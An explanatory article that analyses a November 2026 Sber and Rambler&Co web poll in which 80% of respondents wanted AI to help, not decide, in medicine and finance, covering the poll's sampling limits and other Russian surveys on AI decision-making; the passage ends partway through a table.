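# The 2026 survey in which 80% of Russians wanted AI to advise, not decide

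## The November 2026 survey and who ran it

In November 2026 Sber, Russia's largest bank, and the media company Rambler&Co published a survey of internet users about artificial intelligence (AI). Eighty percent of respondents said that in important matters, such as medicine or finance, AI should help people but not make decisions for them.

Hospitals and banks that adopt AI can limit it to an advisory role, where it gives information or a recommendation and a person makes the decision. They can also use it for automated decisions, which take effect without a person judging the individual case. An opinion poll can show which arrangement people want, but it isn't evidence of whether that arrangement produces good diagnoses and sound loans.

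"Neural networks and society: benefit, trust and skills" ran on Rambler&Co's websites from 13 to 18 November. "Neural networks" is the everyday Russian term for AI tools, and the survey's sponsors used the two terms interchangeably. More than 2,000 internet users took part. Apparently any visitor could choose to respond, so the "Russians" in the headlines were, more precisely, visitors to those sites.

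The results came out on 26 November. The financial news agency ПРАЙМ published the earliest report, *Опрос показал, сколько россиян считают, что ИИ должен давать советы* (2026), at 07:57 Moscow time. It credited the figures to specialists at Sberbank and Rambler&Co, who had compiled them for the news agency RIA Novosti. Five hours later, the technology site CNews published *80% россиян считают, что ИИ должен советовать человеку, а не решать* (2026) ("80% of Russians believe AI should advise people, not decide") and attributed the text to representatives of Sberbank. В городе N (2026), a news site in Nizhny Novgorod, printed the fullest version under the same headline that afternoon.

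All three contain the same grammatical error. In the sentence about people who would give AI simple tasks, the Russian words for "neural networks" and "intelligence" stand side by side with nothing to join them, probably because someone left an edit of "artificial intelligence" unfinished. The three are therefore copies of one press text, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the numbers.

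### The sponsors

Sberbank has called itself Sber since September 2020, when it set out to become a technology company as well as a bank. The Russian Finance Ministry holds 50% plus one voting share, according to the bank's profile at the United Nations Environment Programme Finance Initiative. The state was still the main shareholder in February 2026, when chief executive Herman Gref told reporters that it had received half of Sber's record dividends (TASS, 2026).

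Lending is Sberbank's core business. Its *Summary Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025 list total assets of 68.8 trillion rubles, of which about 48 trillion, or 70%, are loans to customers. Profit for the year was a record 1.7 trillion rubles ($22 billion). The Moscow Times' *Sberbank Reports Record $22Bln Profit in 2025* (2026) quotes Gref calling the integration of AI into the bank's processes and people's daily lives "a key driver of our growth".

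Sber also develops and sells AI. *Sberbank Summarized the Company's Research Activities in 2025* (2026), the company's own summary, posted by the Russian industry association Альянс в сфере искусственного интеллекта, lists 440 scientific papers written with partners and more than 100 patents. Sber's products include a medical chatbot meant to reduce doctors' work at a first appointment. According to the company's profile at CIPR, a Russian technology conference, the chatbot collects the patient's complaints and history, interprets laboratory results and uses the symptoms to estimate how critical the patient's condition is.

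Sber therefore does business in both fields that the survey's main question gave as examples. Respondents' preference for AI as a helper suits Sber as a seller of AI helpers, but is less convenient for it as a bank that automates lending decisions.

Rambler&Co runs some of Russia's most visited websites, including the news sites Lenta.ru and Gazeta.Ru, the Rambler portal and the sports site Championat. According to its profile on Standoff 365, a platform that pays researchers for finding security flaws, the company had over 45.2 million monthly visitors in 2023.

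Sber bought 46.5% of the parent company, Rambler Group, in August 2019. Interfax's *Sberbank to invest another 2 bln rubles in Rambler Group* (2020) quotes the bank's press release on raising that stake to 55%. Later in 2020 Sber bought the other 45% from the billionaire Alexander Mamut and became the group's sole owner, according to EWDN's *Sber completes full acquisition of online media and entertainment group Rambler*.

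However, State Media Monitor's *Rambler&Co*, an August 2026 note from a project that tracks state control of the media, describes an ownership structure for the websites' publishers that is separate from the group's. According to corporate-register records from November 2020, a firm belonging to Sergei Shishkin held slightly more than 80% of the company that operates the media, and the Sber-controlled head company held slightly less than 20%. Ownership was split this way because Russian law limits foreign ownership of a media founder, and non-residents then held more than 40% of Sber's capital. State Media Monitor could not confirm that the split still stood in 2026, or identify who exercised editorial control.

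Sber owns the wider group but may formally hold only a minority of the publishers inside it. This matters less than it might for interpreting the survey, because Sber put its name on the poll and its staff distributed the results.

The two companies timed the survey for the run-up to AI Journey, an international AI conference that Sber organises every year and at which President Vladimir Putin regularly speaks. When asked how they would like to improve their AI skills, 12% of respondents chose specialist conferences "such as AI Journey".

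They had done much the same a year earlier. TASS's *One in four Russians use AI in daily life* (2025) reports on a poll of 130,000 internet users, conducted on Rambler&Co's platforms between 23 and 30 October 2025. Alexander Vedyakhin, a first deputy chairman of Sberbank's executive board, commented on the results ahead of the conference. In that poll, 75% of respondents treated AI's recommendations as advice and acknowledged that AI can be wrong. The move from 75% to 80% should not be read as a trend, because the 2025 figure is about how people treat what AI tells them, while the 2026 figure is about what AI ought to do. The number of participants also fell from 130,000 to a little over 2,000, and the press text doesn't explain why.

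Rambler&Co also polls its visitors about AI at other times of year. In July 2026 it asked which everyday tasks they were ready to use neural networks for. CNews published the result as *Исследование Rambler&Co* (2026) and stated in the headline that 89% of Russians had had a positive experience with the technology in daily life.

### The answers

On the main question, the sponsors reported that 80% wanted AI to help people in important matters, "for example in medicine or finance", but not to make decisions for them. Another 13% were ready to give AI simple tasks and leave the hard ones to people. Only 2% accepted that AI might make decisions independently, if someone had checked its reliability.

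The published shares for this question add up to 95%. Rounding could account for about a point of the gap, which leaves several per cent of respondents with no published answer. They may have had no opinion, wanted AI kept out of such matters entirely or, at the other extreme, been happy for it to decide without any check. The gap is a little odd, because the published shares for four of the survey's other questions add up to exactly 100%.

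The 80% who want AI to help but not decide and the 13% who would delegate simple tasks add up to 93%, which is arguably the better measure of how many respondents want people to keep the hard decisions. The two groups differ over easy cases, but the difference may be smaller than it looks, because respondents who picked "help but not decide" for important matters weren't describing their views on unimportant ones. The sponsors grouped the answers differently in the 2025 poll. TASS counted people willing to delegate "algorithmic tasks" among the 75% who treat AI as an adviser (28% of them), while the 2026 results list people who would delegate simple tasks separately.

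Asked about the next five years, 43% of respondents expected neural networks to make life harder, while roughly 40% expected some benefit. The second group includes more than a quarter of respondents who expected AI to make some everyday chores more convenient and a further 13% who hoped for more noticeable improvements. Publishing these results counts slightly in the sponsors' favour, because a company that wanted only good news about its products would have left them out.

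The question about trust had four published answers:

- the possibility of turning to a human specialist at any moment (37%)
- explanations from the AI of the reasons for its answers (25%)
- published results of independent tests (24%)
- openness from developers about how their models work and how they improve them (14%)

These figures sum to 100%, so respondents evidently had to pick one answer. The 37% are those who put a human specialist first, and the share who would value having one is surely higher.

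That top answer is similar to the main result, but it is a different demand. A bank could let AI refuse loans without human review and still give every refused customer a loan officer's phone number. The customer could reach a person at any moment, but AI would still have made the decision.

Almost a quarter of respondents named published independent tests as what would most raise their trust in AI, yet only 2% would let it decide important matters once its reliability had been checked. Most of the people who want evidence that AI works therefore seem to see such evidence as a reason to use it as a helper, not to hand over the decision.

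Respondents expected the greatest benefit in science, where 30% thought AI would speed up research and discoveries. Medicine came next, with 27% expecting faster and more accurate diagnoses, followed by cities and transport (13%), the environment (12%), cultural heritage (10%) and education (8%). If the same people answered both questions, at least 7% of them must have named medicine as the field of greatest benefit and also wanted AI not to decide important matters, because 80% and 27% add up to 107%. The real overlap is probably much larger. The two views are compatible, since someone can expect AI to make diagnoses more accurate and still want a doctor to make them.

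Asked what they would like AI to do, 43% of respondents chose automating routine tasks and processes, 24% data analysis and reports, and 13% work with texts. Programming was chosen by 10%, as was work with images, video and presentations. The answers thus include both a wish to automate routine work and a wish to keep AI from making decisions. To learn to use AI, 32% preferred free online courses and video lessons, 26% expected to manage by themselves, 19% chose programmes at work or college, and 11% chose classes in libraries, public-service centres or centres for older people.

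### Four steps from advising to deciding

There are arrangements between the headline's "advise" and "decide", and people who agree on the headline can disagree about them. The four steps below differ in what they leave for a person to do. The examples are a chest X-ray with a shadow on it and an application for a consumer loan.

| Step | The X-ray | The loan | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
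| AI explains | AI marks the shadow and lists what could cause it | AI sets out the applicant's income, debts and missed payments | Works out the answer and decides |
| AI recommends | AI suggests a follow-up scan and gives its reasons | AI suggests refusing the loan and gives its reasons | Weighs the suggestion with everything else and decides |
| AI decides subject to approval | AI prepares the order for the scan, which goes out when a doctor confirms it | AI prepares the refusal, which goes out when a loan officer confirms it | Accepts or rejects a finished decision |
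| AI decides alone | AI orders the scan or clears the patient, and no doctor looks at the image | AI sends the refusal, and no loan officer looks at the application | Nothing in the individual case |

AI has an advisory role when it explains or recommends, and it makes an automated decision when it decides alone. Cases where a person approves the AI's recommendation are harder to classify. The doctor or loan officer has the final say and can accept or reject the recommendation, but the AI does the work of reaching the decision. How much the final say matters then depends on whether the person actually reviews the case. A loan officer who confirms two hundred refusals in an hour is not judging individual cases, so those refusals are in effect automated decisions.

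The answer chosen by 80% covers AI that explains or recommends. It is unclear whether these respondents would also accept AI decisions that need a person's approval. If a doctor signs an order that AI has prepared, the doctor could reasonably say the AI helped, while the patient could reasonably feel that the AI made the decision. The published answer uses the verb "help", which the headline replaced with the narrower "advise".

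The loan also raises the question of whose decision it is. The bank decides whether to lend, so an AI that refuses a loan takes that decision away from a loan officer rather than from the customer, who only decides whether to apply.

The 13% do not fit on any single step because they sort cases by difficulty. They might let AI act alone to clear a normal X-ray or approve a small loan to a salaried customer with a clean record. A doctor would decide about a shadow on the lung, and a loan officer about a large loan to someone with irregular earnings, with AI explaining or recommending at most. How much AI decides then depends on who separates the easy cases from the hard ones. If AI does, it is already making a fairly important decision, because no doctor will see the X-rays it classes as easy.

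Only the 2% clearly accept AI deciding alone, and only on a condition. Meeting it would presumably mean testing how often the AI misses a tumour on an X-ray, or how often it refuses loans to people who would have repaid. The published answer doesn't specify who would do the testing or how low the error rate would have to be.

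## What a poll of website visitors can show

How well the survey's percentages describe Russians in general depends on who answered and on what exactly the poll asked them.

The survey appears to have been an opt-in web poll, in which visitors decide for themselves whether to take part. In a probability sample, the pollster selects people at random, so each member of the population has a known chance of selection. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, describes its method in a *Q&A* (2026) with Courtney Kennedy, who oversees its methods. Pew picks addresses at random from a list of all US homes and writes to them by post, and people can't sign themselves up.

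Random selection makes a person's chance of being sampled unrelated to their opinions. The Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, compares it to tasting soup. If the cook has stirred well, one spoonful is enough, however big the pot. An opt-in poll is like a spoonful from an unstirred pot, which may still represent the whole, especially if the soup was fairly even to begin with.

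Probability samples have problems too. *Survey Experience and Nonresponse in an Online Probability Panel* (2025) describes very low response rates as a significant challenge for online probability panels, and someone who throws away Pew's letter opts out much as a visitor who ignores a web poll does. Kennedy also mentions probability-based election polls that were "way off" because the pollsters weighted them badly. But pollsters who draw a random sample at least know whom they invited.

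### Who is missing

People who are offline could not take part. In 2025, 91% of Russians aged 15 and over went online, according to *Интернет стал нормой жизни россиян* ("The internet has become the norm for Russians"; Kuzina and Shcherbakov, 2026), an analysis of official statistics by Moscow's Higher School of Economics. Among those aged 65 and over, the share was 65%, ranging from 86% in Moscow to 38% in the Oryol region.

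This gap has a limited effect on the result. If the poll had measured everyone online perfectly, the overall figure would be between 73%, if none of the remaining 9% agreed, and 82%, if all of them did.

Most adults in Russia don't visit Rambler&Co's websites in a given month. Even if each of the company's roughly 45 million monthly visitors were a different adult living in Russia, about 70 million other adults would not have visited.

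The results also leave out visitors who saw the poll and skipped it. The two thousand participants were fewer than one in 20,000 of the sites' monthly visitors, although most of the rest probably never saw the invitation. A survey called "Neural networks and society" presumably attracts people who are keen on AI or annoyed by it, and it isn't clear which group would respond more.

Two polls of AI use hint that Rambler&Co's respondents may be unusual. In an October 2025 poll on the same sites, one in four respondents said they used AI in daily life regularly or occasionally, TASS reported. *Опрос показал, сколько россиян использовали нейросети за последний год* (RIA Novosti, 2026) reports that 78% of Russian internet users had used neural networks in the past year, according to a July 2026 survey by VCIOM, the Russian Public Opinion Research Center, a large state-owned pollster. The polls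 were nine months apart and asked different questions (someone who tried a chatbot once last winter would count toward the 78% but probably not the one in four), but a gap this wide is hard to explain by wording and timing alone.

### What weighting can repair

Pollsters try to correct a lopsided sample by weighting it. If people over 65 make up 10% of respondents but 20% of adults, each of them counts double. This fixes the age mix but can't change which older people took part, so a pensioner who reads Lenta.ru and answers polls about AI stands in for one in Oryol who has never been online. Weighting works only if, within each group, the people who took part think like the people who didn't.

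American elections offer a test of that assumption because poll estimates can be compared with the vote count. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, examined the 2024 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 Americans from the polling company YouGov's opt-in panel. The survey's researchers had matched respondents to randomly drawn adults on traits such as gender and race. The matched sample still understated Donald Trump's share of the vote in every state, typically by about 13 points, while the estimates for Kamala Harris were off by about 5. Part of the Trump gap came from including people who were undecided or didn't vote, but his share was still too low when Chooi counted every "not sure" response as a vote for him.

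Weighting then removed most of the error, but the study's organisers calculated the weights after the election, using the actual results. Pollsters could not weight the Sber survey this way because there is no national vote on whether AI should decide about loans.

It isn't clear that Sber and Rambler&Co weighted their results at all. Even the fullest published text, in В городе N, has no mention of it. Also absent are:

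- the exact wording of the questions and the full list of answers
- the order in which the answers appeared
- the participants' ages, sexes and regions, and any breakdown of the answers by age
- how the sites invited people, and whether anything stopped one person from answering twice

The lack of an age breakdown is especially unfortunate, because age is the first thing a reader would want to check in a poll about new technology run on long-established news and sports sites.

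### How large the error could be

The usual margin of error covers only chance variation in random sampling, so it doesn't apply to these 2,000 respondents, who were not randomly selected. For a random sample of that size, the 95% margin of error for a result of 80% would be 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 2,000), or about 1.8 points, so the true figure would very probably lie between 78% and 82%.

Meng derived an expression for the whole error in a sample average, whatever way the sample came about:

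error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

N is the size of the population and n is the number of people who took part. The standard deviation σ measures how divided the population is. For a yes-or-no question it equals √(p(1 − p)), where p is the true share, so it is 0.4 if the true share is 80%. ρ is the correlation across the whole population between taking part and holding the view. If people who hold the view are exactly as likely to take part as people who don't, ρ is zero and so is the error. The expression is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any sample as long as people's recorded answers are true.

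If Russia has roughly 115 million adults, the middle term for 2,000 participants is about 240, and a correlation of 0.001 gives an error of 0.001 × 240 × 0.4 = 0.096, or 9.6 points. The population figure needn't be exact, since the error would be 9.4 points with 110 million adults and 9.8 with 120 million. If the correlation is 0.001, then, the poll is about as accurate as a random sample of 17 Russian adults, which would typically be wrong by the same amount.

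That comparison is a bit unfair to the poll, because 0.001 is larger here than it looks. When only one adult in 57,500 takes part, the correlation can't get far from zero. Meng's limits put the maximum at about 0.002 for a true share of 80%, and the poll would reach it only if every participant held the view. A correlation of 0.001 would therefore produce about half the largest possible upward bias.

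The bias is easier to judge in terms of how much more willing one side was to answer. The table shows the true share calculated from the published 80%, using the same 115 million adults.

| How likely people who hold the view were to take part, compared with everyone else | True share | Error in the poll | Correlation (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 89% | 9 points too low | −0.0012 |
| Equally likely | 80% | none | 0 |
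| 1.5 times as likely | 73% | 7 points too high | 0.0007 |
| 1.8 times as likely | 69% | 11 points too high | 0.0010 |
| Twice as likely | 67% | 13 points too high | 0.0012 |
| Four times as likely | 50% | 30 points too high | 0.0025 |

(The error for a correlation of 0.001 is 11 points here, not 9.6, because σ is larger when the true share is 69% than when it is 80%.)

The poll can't show which row is right. As Meng points out, a sample contains only people who took part, so it holds no direct information about how they differ from those who didn't. A ratio of 1.5 or even 2 is easy to imagine for a voluntary poll on a subject that people have feelings about. A ratio of 4 is much harder to believe, because the view is fairly mild and doesn't make people eager to answer a poll.

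More participants, even as many as the 130,000 in the 2025 poll, would not have reduced the error if the same kinds of people had answered in the same proportions. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) documents this problem in Delphi-Facebook, the largest public health survey ever conducted in the United States, which put vaccination well above the official count. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to that analysis, objects that Meng's correlation becomes hard to interpret when people misreport things about themselves, because it then mixes up who answered with whether they answered truthfully. The objection is fair, and untruthful answers are a real problem in opt-in polls.

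### Careless and false answers

*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports a Pew study of 11,114 people who took an American opt-in survey in November 2024. The survey included four trap questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no. Ten percent of respondents claimed to have visited the International Space Station, 9% to have received payments in 2023 from a railway agency that closed in 1920, 8% to have served on a type of icebreaker of which only two were ever built, and 6% to use Fizzypress, a social network Pew had made up. In all, 18% answered yes to at least one of these questions.

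Inattentive respondents tend to say yes to everything. Of the whole sample, 7% said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions, and removing those who failed the trap questions cut this to 1%. In an earlier Pew comparison, the equivalent share was 8% in opt-in samples and between 1% and 2% in probability-based panels. Inattentive respondents also tend to pick answers near the top of a list, so it would be useful to know the order of the answers in the Sber poll.

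These rates don't apply directly to the Russian poll, because Pew's bogus respondents mostly want the rewards that survey companies pay, and the Russian press text has no mention of payment. Someone who answers a poll beside a news story without being paid has less reason to lie, but may not think much harder about the answers.

The published results also limit how many respondents could have been clicking at random. Random clicks spread evenly over the answers, so if the main question had four answers, a quarter of the random clickers would have chosen to let AI decide. Only 2% of all respondents chose that answer, so random clickers can't have been more than about 8% of the total. People who always pick the first or most agreeable answer are harder to rule out. But if they made up 18% of the sample, the same share as failed Pew's traps, and all of them chose "help but not decide", the share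 choosing it among everyone else would still be 76%.

The 2% figure is much less reliable. It represents about 40 people, and a few dozen careless clicks could account for nearly all of them. Opt-in polls have gone most badly wrong on rare answers. Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* describes how a poll for The Economist, drawn from YouGov's opt-in panel, appeared to show a substantial share of young Americans denying the Holocaust. When Pew asked a probability sample, very few denied it.

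### The wording

According to the sponsors' text, 80% of Russians are "convinced" that AI should help a person in important matters but not make decisions in that person's place. Both halves are hard to object to, since help is welcome almost by definition and the Russian phrase for deciding in someone's place (*решать за него*) suggests taking over, as an overbearing relative might. If respondents saw similar wording, many may have agreed with the sentiment without having any particular arrangement for using AI in mind.

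In fairness, the condition about checked reliability also made the answer at the other end easier to choose, and it still attracted hardly anybody.

The headlines replaced "help" with "advise", and ПРАЙМ did the same in its opening sentence. The change matters because much help isn't advice. Someone might be glad to have a program type up a doctor's notes or find a customer's missing documents, and still not want its advice on a tumour or a mortgage.

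The question also combined medicine and finance, apparently with no way to answer separately for each. Someone might be happy for a bank's software to block a suspicious card payment without consulting an employee, but still insist that a doctor read a scan. Respondents with mixed views had to answer based on whichever example mattered more to them, and since the question was about "important matters" in general, some may have been thinking of neither.

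None of the published answers lets a respondent reject AI altogether. In VCIOM's *Этика искусственного интеллекта* (2026) ("The ethics of artificial intelligence"), 9% of Russians opposed the use of AI in principle and another 67% wanted it only in some areas of life. If 9% of the Sber poll's respondents also opposed AI in principle, at least 4% must have picked one of the published answers, because the sponsors left only 5% of answers unpublished. "Help but not decide" was probably the least bad option for them. The number could be higher, because some of those who want AI only in certain areas would surely leave out medicine or finance.

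The survey's other questions support this reading. Expecting neural networks to make life harder was the answer of 43% of respondents, and 80% chose "help but not decide". If the same people answered both questions, at least 23% of respondents gave both answers, which is more than half of the pessimists. They may well prefer AI that helps to AI that decides, but their answers don't show that they want its help.

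Rambler&Co's own July 2026 poll shows how much the figures can depend on which answers are offered. The company asked internet users about the limits of what they would delegate to AI. According to CNews, 39% had no firm objection to smart services on any subject as long as they kept control and could re-check the result, while 38% chose an answer calling AI's advice valuable on finance, investment, legal questions and health. Both views seem compatible with "help but not decide", and together they come to 77%. Splitting roughly the same opinion into two answers produced two results just under 40%.

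### The sponsor's interest

Sber, which benefits when the public welcomes AI helpers, regularly publishes findings like this. In July 2026, Nechaev's *Отношение к ИИ*, in the newspaper Argumenty i Fakty, presented results from a Sber laboratory's six years of tracking attitudes to AI, under a headline about more than 80% of Russians supporting AI development.

There is no sign that anybody invented or altered the numbers. A sponsor has more influence, quite legitimately, over which questions to ask, which answers to offer and how to summarise the results. After the 2025 poll, Sberbank's Alexander Vedyakhin told TASS that "Russians believe in AI's potential", citing the 15% who were confident that it would significantly extend human life and the 35% who thought so with reservations. He didn't mention the other half of the respondents. In its July text, Rambler&Co praised its respondents for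 a "fairly mature approach" to delegation, which suggests that the company considers their answer the sensible one.

However, the sponsors put the finding that 43% expect a harder life near the top of the press text. If their commercial interest affected the poll, it was most likely through the answer options, since a firm that sells AI might not think to include "I don't want AI involved in this".

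### What the poll establishes

The main result is at least of a kind that opt-in polls measure relatively well. Kennedy says they can give much the same answer as probability-based polls when the aim is only to measure the opinion of all adults on a given topic. They do worse with subgroups, such as young adults, and with rare attitudes, but an 80% majority on one broad question is neither. The main reply to doubts about the sample is VCIOM's July survey, in which most Russians also wanted AI to propose options and a person to decide.

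The size of the majority also makes the result more credible. If the true share were only half, people who favour "help but not decide" would have to have been four times as likely as everyone else to take part for the poll to show 80%. So it is reasonable to believe that most Russian internet users, and probably most Russians, would pick this answer over the alternatives offered. But the method can't support an estimate much more precise than between two-thirds and nine-tenths.

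In the poll, 93% of respondents would keep hard decisions with people. If the public were evenly split on this, people with that view would have to have been about 13 times as likely as the rest to take part, which is very implausible. The poll is weaker evidence that Russians want AI's advice on their health or money, because it didn't give respondents the option to turn that advice down.

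## Other Russian surveys on AI advice and AI decisions

Several other pollsters have asked Russians which decisions AI should make, some using random samples. Large majorities of their respondents also want people to make the important decisions. Far fewer would turn to AI for help with an important decision of their own. That reluctance is hard to reconcile with Russian banks' figures on how many people already ask AI about money.

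### Who should have the final say

The closest match to Sber's question is in VCIOM's survey on AI ethics, published on 27 July 2026. Most Russians wanted AI to suggest options and a person to decide. Kozlova's *ВЦИОМ: треть россиян не верит в способность ИИ принимать этичные решения* (2026), on the technology site iXBT, reports that 82% wanted this for matters of life and health.

The 82% figure deserves slight caution, because Kozlova dates one of VCIOM's earlier results to 2025, while VCIOM dates it to 2024. That error doesn't make the figure wrong, though, and the figure fits what VCIOM's expert Oleg Mavrin told the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. In Latun's *Никакой морали* (2026) ("No morals"), Mavrin says that most people insist on keeping a human as the last resort where mistakes would be most serious.

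VCIOM also chooses its respondents better than a website can. Smak, Karpova and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Monitoring*, describe two methods for its daily surveys. Interviewers either phone 1,600 adults, drawn at random from all landline and mobile numbers in use in Russia, or question members of an online panel whom VCIOM recruited during random phone interviews. VCIOM then weights the answers and reports a maximum sampling error of 2.5 to 3.1 points. If the July survey followed either method, its 82% supports Sber's 80% without the weakness of a volunteer sample.

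Only 6% of VCIOM's respondents thought AI can already make decisions in line with ethical and moral norms, and 33% thought it never will. Mavrin added that eight in ten don't believe algorithms can act ethically. Subtracting the 33% from that group leaves roughly 47% who apparently think AI can't do this yet but might one day, so a good part of the objection may be to today's AI.

Mavrin himself grants that neural networks nearly always beat people at narrow, well-defined tasks, but he thinks they lack an inner criterion of truth and can't bear responsibility for the consequences of their decisions. Unlike an objection based on errors, the point about responsibility doesn't get weaker as AI makes fewer of them, because a bank's software can't answer for any mortgage it wrongly refuses.

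In August 2021 a research centre at HSE, the Higher School of Economics, surveyed 2,007 adults in 43 regions about more ordinary decisions. It asked whether a person or an AI system should in future make the final decision on "civil issues". The examples it gave were public-service and tax websites and automatic grading in a student's digital profile. Eighty-five percent wanted people to decide. Young people and people with high incomes favoured AI more than others did.

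A tax bill or a school mark matters less than a diagnosis, so the HSE result suggests that many Russians wanted people to have the final say even over fairly routine administration. The result is less informative about AI's advisory role, because the question offered a choice between a person and a system, with no option for a person advised by a system. The 85% may therefore include both people who would welcome AI's recommendations and people who would not want them.

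GxP News' *Russians remain cautious about entrusting their healthcare to artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an online survey of 600 people across Russia in July 2025. In it, 32% answered that doctors should play the key role with AI as their assistant, 22% thought that AI isn't ready to replace doctors yet but may be later, and a third were convinced that it never will. If respondents had to pick one answer, about 87% picked one that leaves doctors in charge for now, so the gap between the 32% and Sber's 80% comes largely from how the pollster divided up the answers.

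Of the same 600 people, 19% said their trust in a doctor who uses AI had fallen, and 12% said it had risen. By contrast, in a 2023 VCIOM survey, also reported in GxP News, 27% expected AI to improve relations between doctors and patients, and 13% expected it to make them worse. Trust and relations are slightly different things, and neither result is lopsided enough to settle whether Russian patients want their doctor to have an AI adviser.

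Russians are more positive about AI's medical results. In a VCIOM survey from November 2024, 43% thought that using AI for diagnosis and treatment recommendations could improve patients' health, while 12% thought it would not be useful, according to Interfax's *Over 40% of Russians feel positive about AI in healthcare* (2024). Among people under 24, 57% thought it could improve patients' health, the highest share of any age group. But 16% thought it would not be useful, which tied with people aged 33 to 42 for the highest share. Young people were evidently less likely to be undecided.

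### Areas where people reject AI's advice too

On some subjects, Russians object to AI even as an adviser. In May 2026 VCIOM asked 1,600 adults in which parts of life AI should not be used. According to www1.ru's *Love, Faith, and Power* (2026), 77% opposed its use in matters of love, 73% opposed its advice on faith, and 59% did not want algorithms to take part in governing the country, but 61% were ready to entrust AI with forecasting the weather and detecting financial crime. VCIOM's Ksenia Demina explains that people are stricter about AI where they expect sincerity and personal involvement, and more relaxed where it looks like a reliable technical tool.

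Medicine and finance include both technical tasks, such as reading a scan, and non-technical ones, such as telling someone they have cancer. VCIOM's earlier ratings of trust in AI follow a similar order. In an October 2024 phone survey, 44% trusted AI in virtual assistants and 42% in creative work, but only 19% in the economy, the social sphere or military affairs, according to TASS's *To trust or not to trust*.

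Life.ru's *Пользуются, но не доверяют* (2026) ("They use it but don't trust it") reports a poll of almost 6,000 people by the film site Kino Mail and the streaming service Start. Seventy-seven percent of respondents were not ready to let AI run a city, even if it did so better than a person.

The words "even if" make this question useful. In most surveys, respondents who refuse to let AI decide may simply expect it to make mistakes. The wording here rules out that explanation, at least for respondents who accepted the premise. In the same poll, 52% agreed that a neural network could reach a more objective decision than a person in some disputes. The two shares add up to 129%, so at least 29% of respondents thought AI could sometimes be more objective and still wouldn't let it run their city. Finding out why would take experiments, and a city government is a special case because residents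 can vote a mayor out.

Asked what they would refuse to hand over to AI, 25% of respondents in the same poll named the choice of a partner, 24% important life decisions, 21% health and 18% personal finances. They probably had to name just one thing, as the four shares add up to 88%, which would leave room for a few less popular answers. The 21% are then probably the people for whom keeping AI out of decisions about their health matters most. If respondents could name several things, the figures would mean that 79% had no objection to AI deciding about their health, nearly the reverse of every other survey.

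The table sets out the questions on decisions that come closest to Sber's.

| Pollster and date | Respondents | Subject of the question | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, August 2021 | 2,007 adults in 43 regions | Final decisions on civil matters in future | 85% wanted a person to make them |
| GxP News (reporting), July 2025 | 600 people online | Doctors and AI | 32% wanted doctors in the key role and AI assisting |
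| VCIOM, May 2026 | 1,600 adults | AI taking part in governing the country | 59% against |
| VCIOM, July 2026 | Adults across Russia | AI in matters of life and health | 82% saw it only as a support tool |
| Kino Mail and Start, November 2026 | Almost 6,000 people | AI running a city, even if better than a person | 77% not ready to allow it |
| Sber and Rambler&Co, November 2026 | Over 2,000 website visitors | AI in important matters, such as medicine or finance | 80% wanted it to help but not decide |

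### Why 85%, 82% and 80% are not a trend

The successive results of 85% (HSE), 82% (VCIOM) and 80% (Sber) aren't evidence that attitudes gradually softened, because the three questions had little in common. HSE asked about taxes and school marks, VCIOM about life and health, and Sber about "important matters" in general. HSE's respondents chose between a person and a machine, while Sber's could choose a mixture. Sber's respondents also volunteered. Any of these differences could easily move a result by five points in either direction.

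The technology people were judging had also changed. HSE ran its survey more than a year before ChatGPT came out, when few Russians could have tried a general-purpose chatbot. Someone who distrusted "an AI system" in 2021 may have been thinking of a tax website or a smart speaker.

Trends are visible only where a pollster has repeated its own question, as VCIOM has. In both 2023 and July 2026, 67% of Russians wanted AI only in some areas of life. Support for using it everywhere went from 18% to 19%, and opposition in principle from 11% to 9%, both within the sampling error. But the share who want producers to label images, products and decisions made with AI rose from 69% in 2023 to 73% in 2024 and 77% in 2026.

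Average support was steady, but some groups differed. In VCIOM's July survey, 24% of men supported using AI everywhere, which implies that about 15% of women did. Among millennials, whom VCIOM defines as people born between 1982 and 2000, support was between 27% and 29%.

Karpenko's *Большая часть населения России поддерживает развитие ИИ* (2026) ("Most of Russia's population supports the development of AI"), on the state broadcaster's site Vesti, reports another VCIOM survey from July. The share of Russian internet users who had experience with neural networks had grown from 73% to 78%. Yet 64% expected AI to do them personally more good than harm over the next three to five years, and 19% expected more harm, the same shares as half a year earlier. So far, wider use doesn't seem to have changed people's minds about AI's benefits or its proper limits.

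(The headline on that article goes further than the survey. A person can expect to benefit from AI without supporting its development, or support it for the country's sake without expecting much personally.)

Sber's laboratory of neuroscience and human behaviour tracked how Russians perceived AI from 2019 to 2025, using 14 pairs of opposite descriptions such as "transparent" and "foggy", or "controllable" and "uncontrollable". Asking about the same pairs over six years is a sound way to detect change. According to CNews' *Лаборатория нейронаук «Сбера»: как изменилось отношение россиян к ИИ за 6 лет* (2026), most respondents in 2019 saw AI as an understandable and predictable algorithm, mainly because they associated it with voice assistants.

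The pairs describe how AI seems to people, not what they would let it do. Public reporting has also made the laboratory's best-known result less precise. Nechaev's headline says that over 80% of Russians support AI's development, but the browser title of the same page says they consider it useful. Someone could hold either view and still want a person to make the important decisions.

### Whether people want the advice

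VCIOM's survey on personal finance comes closest to measuring whether people want AI's help at all. The pollster questioned 1,301 adults on 25 and 26 August 2026 and released the results on 24 November, two days before Sber's. Vesti's *Опрос: меньше 10% россиян готовы доверять важные финансовые решения ИИ* (2026) ("Poll: fewer than 10% of Russians are ready to trust AI with important financial decisions") has the fullest list of answers.

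The headline's phrase "trusting AI with the decision" is misleading, because it suggests handing the decision over. According to the article beneath it, 9% of respondents were ready to *turn to* AI when making important financial decisions, such as buying or renting a home, repaying a loan early or investing, which gives AI an advisory role. The 9% therefore means that about nine in ten did not choose even AI's help with such decisions, not that 91% wanted to keep the final say.

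The other uses were more popular. The right-hand column gives the part that AI would play in each.

| Use of AI in personal finance | Share ready for it | AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining financial terms and documents | 44% | Explains |
| Giving a further assessment of a financial decision | 36% | Recommends |
| Explaining economic events | 31% | Explains |
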